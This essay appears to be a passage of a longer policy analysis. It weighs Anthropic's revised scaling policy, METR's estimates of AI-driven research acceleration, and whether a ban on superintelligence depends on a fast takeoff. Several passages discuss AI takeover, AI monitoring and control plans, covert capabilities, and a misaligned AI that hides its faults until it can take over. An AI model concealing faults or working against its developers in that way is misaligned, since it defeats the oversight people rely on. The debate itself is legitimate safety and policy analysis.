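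Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

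Anthropic (2026) also explained what had gone wrong. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the available tests couldn't settle whether they had passed them. Governments had been slow to act. According to the research organisation RAND, the strongest level of security the company might need was "currently not possible". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did.

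In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If all competitors with comparable models can make a strong case for their safety, it will delay if necessary to match them. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause. ControlAI wrongly said that the 2023 policy let a company set its commitments aside if a rival might overtake it, but that description is much closer to the truth for the new version.

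The defenders can point to real gains. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons research, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters almost three months early. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require such frameworks, which is partly what Hubinger predicted.

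But the American laws leave the choice of safeguards to the companies, whereas Hubinger's plan needed hard limits. One reader who reviewed his essay in early 2025 concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies enforced by international regulation might be. Hubinger replied, correctly, that government had always been part of the plan, but that part has so far failed. It is much harder to say whether scaling policies made strict regulation less likely, as ControlAI feared, since governments had other reasons to put competitiveness first.

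### Crossing the threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The most important threshold for Leahy and Alfour's argument concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and at double the rate it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

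Anthropic says this threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has proved hard to define. On 8 July 2026 it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If METR still couldn't be sure after seeing extensive private data, the critics were right that a threshold does little to restrain AI development when nobody can tell whether a model has passed it.

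Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, also covers the danger from misaligned models. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", though it lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. This kind of claim stops being reassuring as models improve. But the policy did lead Anthropic to publish a detailed argument and let outsiders criticize it publicly, which is roughly the verification Ball wants.

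On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

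Very little followed automatically under Anthropic's policy. It requires outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, no released model had clearly crossed it. The promise to delay applies when Anthropic is well ahead, but Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Deutscher (2026) adds in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions,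 Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 engineers to safety work and that OpenAI reported a similar step with its next flagship model.

The delay is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down by choice. It also weakens the case Anthropic made in February. Its closest rival did not simply race ahead, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, as the critics said it would. Six weeks is also very little time for the scientific breakthroughs that Leahy and his co-authors think are necessary.

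Amodei himself no longer relies on voluntary action. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that Amodei's essay was a sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown. Amodei now wants governments to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal the same day. This would give scaling policies the force of law, much as Christiano and Karnofsky had hoped in 2023. Amodei also wants regulators to keep AI from rapidly improving itself, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls a speed limit. ControlAI's brief for regulators calls for prohibiting AI from improving AI at any speed.

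## Does the case for prohibition depend on a fast takeoff?

Conjecture and ControlAI have argued both that the pace of AI improving AI is dangerous and that such AI would be dangerous even if it improved slowly, and they usually make the two arguments together. The first argument supports a speed limit, but a ban at any speed makes sense only if the second is right.

### Soon, fast and out of control

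Their case combines a claim about timelines (superintelligence will come soon), a claim about takeoff (it will follow AGI quickly) and a claim about control (nobody knows how to keep it doing what people want). Any one of these could be true without the others. An economist might expect AGI next year and then decades of gradual improvement. A general might expect a takeoff of a few months and believe that whoever built superintelligence first would control it.

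Leahy and his co-authors rely most on the claim about takeoff, which is why they reject trial and error. Miotti emphasizes control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Docker asked him why *A Narrow Path* expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. Miotti said that three years reflected forecasts such as Altman's, and that 15 allowed for scaling to slow down while better algorithms kept progress going. But he didn't think the exact timeframe mattered much, because the main problem was that nobody had solved control.

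Miotti was talking about when superintelligence would arrive, however, not how long it would take to get there from AGI. A distant date gives governments longer to prepare, but it gives engineers no practice with AGI itself if the takeoff then lasts a month. His answer therefore shows that the case can hold if superintelligence is far off, but not that it can hold if the takeoff is slow.

Another of his arguments applies however fast the takeoff is. He said that even if one company learned to control its systems, nothing would make its rivals or other countries use the same method. That is a good reason for binding rules, but once such a method existed, a law could require it without banning superintelligence.

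Alfour and Miotti helped write the two organisations' guide to their opponents. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion by what people expect superintelligence to do:

- Believers in "dominance" expect the first country or company to build it to gain an overwhelming military and economic lead.
- Believers in "extinction" expect humanity to lose control of it and probably die out.
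- Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work while leaving states and the economy recognisable.

The dominance and extinction camps largely agree that AI will improve very fast, but they disagree about whether people can control it. Most of the replacement camp expects slower progress, although the authors also put Altman and Amodei in that camp because of some of their essays. The authors admit that many experts fit more than one category.

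The scheme lacks a clear place for someone who expects a slow takeoff and still fears losing control. Amadori and colleagues do mention one route to that outcome, in which competing organisations hand more and more decisions to AI until people can't take them back. This doesn't require a fast takeoff, but it may not require superintelligence either, so a ban that leaves other AI development legal would only partly prevent it.

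### If the takeoff lasts years

A slower takeoff would leave safety work less far behind, as some invented numbers show. Suppose it takes 12 months to test a model, fix its faults and write rules based on the results. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period, so the newest model ends up eight times as capable as the one tested. If capability doubles every two months, it doubles six times, and the newest model is 64 times as capable. Doing the safety work in six months would bring the gap back to a factor of eight. The gap therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up capability growth.

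In 2025, LessWrong readers argued about a slower takeoff in the comments on an essay by another group that wants superintelligence halted. The group had written that AI far surpasses humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics and programming, among other things. A defender of the essay admitted that the claim was exaggerated, but asked whether three years of near-human AI before obvious superintelligence would change the conclusion.

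The critic thought a slower takeoff would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, because people would then meet superintelligence in a world already full of AI roughly as capable as they are. Another participant found it plausible that researchers would have at least six months to a year with AI that was very helpful for safety work. Neither thought the danger would disappear. If the risk were 90%, for example, cutting it to a third would still leave 30%.

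Another defender denied that gradual progress helps much. He compared AI to a dragon that someone raises in a city. The owner can learn only while the dragon is too weak to burn the city down, and must then hope the lessons still apply once it is strong enough, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. He imagined 24 differences between AI that can't overpower people and AI that can. If researchers had seen early signs of 12 and foreseen six more, the other six would still surprise them.

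The critic answered that new conditions alone don't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agreed that AI would be much more worrying if it were working against its makers, because it might reveal a fault only when it was ready to take over. So the length of the takeoff matters less if the worst faults stay hidden however long people look for them. To convince someone who expects a slow takeoff that a ban is justified, Conjecture and ControlAI would need to show that these faults would stay hidden. So far they have mostly argued from how little anyone understands neural networks.

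The writer who described the dragon also doubted that companies would stop and wait for solutions even if they had the time. He conceded that if this were the only obstacle, the best policy might be something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

### How much faster AI is improving

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

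METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

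Two critics offered other explanations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, pointed out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI programmers with that speedup. Anthropic's models show one similar jump about a year later, which may have come from the same kind of training.

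Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looked at the chips that researchers use to test ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas also has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli used a model in which progress in software is proportional to

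(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By this formula, tripling the rate of progress takes about seven times the labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times the labour and three times the compute if both increase. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, governments could slow AI research considerably by limiting the chips available for it.

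The METR estimate also provides little evidence about research that has no clear right answer. It rests on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR is unsure how closely those scores track broader real-world ability. Models are also getting close to the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further progress.

If models are weaker at open-ended work, that would delay full automation of AI research, but research could still accelerate because human researchers can supply the judgement. It may be hard to tell whether models are weaker at this work. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

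Forecasters therefore disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview. He argues that every supposed barrier to deep learning, the method behind current AI, has fallen within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate is the large amount of data models need to learn, but AI research can generate plenty of it. Many in the replacement camp think today's methods won't lead to AGI without major scientific breakthroughs, which they don't expect soon. But the statements Amadori and colleagues cite for this view date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't reflect the acceleration METR measured.

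### Why twice as fast is not yet a runaway

AI progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Otherwise it may speed up and then hold steady, like a car that goes from 30 to 60 miles an hour and stays at 60.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability takes six months to double. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the total time is 6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … months, which never exceeds 30 months however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but capability could grow a great deal first. If each doubling instead takes 20% more time than the one before, the tenth alone takes about 31 months. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, later doublings could still speed up, slow down or keep taking six months.

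Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must already be helping. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so progress at twice the normal speed meant an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still contributes only a factor of three, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which means they have to improve three times as fast as before.

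Cotra's own range for this is two to three times. She then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means that tripling progress through labour alone takes nine times the labour. After accounting for researchers using up the easy ideas first, she arrived at roughly ten times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. She warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also implies sharply diminishing returns, since about ten times the labour has only doubled the pace.

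In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought described a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. METR's findings made him much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that the loop would then keep accelerating. He thought that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power ruled out the most sceptical economic models, but not a later shortage or a need for ever larger training runs to discover the next algorithms. He considered an intelligence explosion, in which the loop keeps accelerating, far from inevitable.

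METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

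The evidence supports a short timeline better than it supports a takeoff of weeks or months. This is a problem for Leahy and his co-authors, because their objection to trial and error depends mainly on a fast takeoff. Still, the evidence is much better than what they had in 2024, when they had to rely on a mechanism and a guess.

### Testing at each step

Google DeepMind plans to keep building and testing AI systems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept much of what ControlAI believes: AI has no obvious ceiling at human ability, powerful systems may arrive by 2030, and automated research might lead to runaway AI progress. But they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI won't make large sudden jumps in general ability if computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually.

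This assumption concerns ability relative to inputs, and DeepMind explicitly sets no limit on how much can happen in a month. A developer could still test its methods at each small step up in ability, even if the steps came every few weeks. DeepMind would first train models to behave well, using AI to help people supervise tasks too difficult to check alone. It would then monitor the models and restrict their access in case they still misbehave.

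If AI ability jumps instead of improving continuously, Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely have missed some major problem. Even continuous progress could be too fast for people who need six months to understand a test result. DeepMind proposes giving AI more of the safety work, which puts a great deal of trust in the systems being tested. The plan covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later, but in a fast takeoff superintelligence might arrive in the same year as AI at that level.

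### A slowdown that ends in superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, proposes slowing down before that point. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, America and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo co-wrote it, and Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan in their summary of his interview. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies and lets the other verify what those companies do. The companies publish their research, and in the mid-2030s they pause at AI that outperforms top human experts. If nobody has learned to align anything stronger, the pause can continue indefinitely.

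Kokotajlo shares ControlAI's fear of faults that stay hidden until it is too late, and he thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment. He doubts that humans could do it in a decade without AI help. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving AI would rule out much of this help.

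*Plan A* handles cheating better than a ban would. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. Under a ban, the legal projects would not advance, so a secret project with better algorithms would eventually overtake them.

But the plan depends on its human-level AI researchers being trustworthy. If they only seemed trustworthy, many companies in many countries would by then be relying on them. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. If the takeoff would have been slow anyway, the world would have delayed superintelligence and built an elaborate inspection system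 for less benefit than its authors expect. The economy would hardly stagnate during the delay, though, since they imagine it roughly doubling every year.

### Building resilience

Governments could also prepare society for AI's effects and leave its development largely alone. Shah and colleagues include some preparation of this kind in their measures against misuse, such as using AI to quickly patch security flaws in critical infrastructure. As a main strategy, preparation best fits the replacement camp, because people who expect states and the economy to keep their basic structure can also expect time to adapt. Amadori and colleagues report that those in the camp who foresee mass unemployment have proposed a universal basic income and a shift of taxes from labour to capital.

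Much of this would be worth doing however fast the takeoff is, because hospitals and power companies need better defences against AI that already exists. But if the takeoff is fast, reforms that take years will come too late, and better defences may not stop a system that is more capable than the defenders. Wrongly expecting a slow takeoff could then lead to the loss of control that ControlAI wants to prevent.

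### What a mistaken ban would cost

If the takeoff is slow and researchers can learn to control AI along the way, a 20-year ban would delay medical and scientific advances that people could have had safely, and some people might die whom those advances would have saved. The ban would also give governments powers of inspection and punishment that they didn't need.

A ban that collapsed could be worse than none. Kokotajlo warns that if a deal to slow down fails, companies might resume the race with ten or even 100 times the computing power, which would make the takeoff faster. *Plan A* therefore has countries destroy the data centres they built under the deal if it breaks down. A longer ban would need an equally drastic safeguard, unless it also stopped the stock of chips from growing.

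Miotti thinks the lost benefits would be modest, because a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI alone. He told Docker that, at current rates, AI would automate the vast majority of labour within the 20 years even without superintelligence. But AI that could do most human work could probably also do a lot of AI research, which he and his co-authors regard as the last step before superintelligence. For this automation to happen, regulators would have to let companies get very close to superintelligence and trust them not to build it. If regulators stopped companies much earlier, much of the automation Miotti expects would be delayed too.
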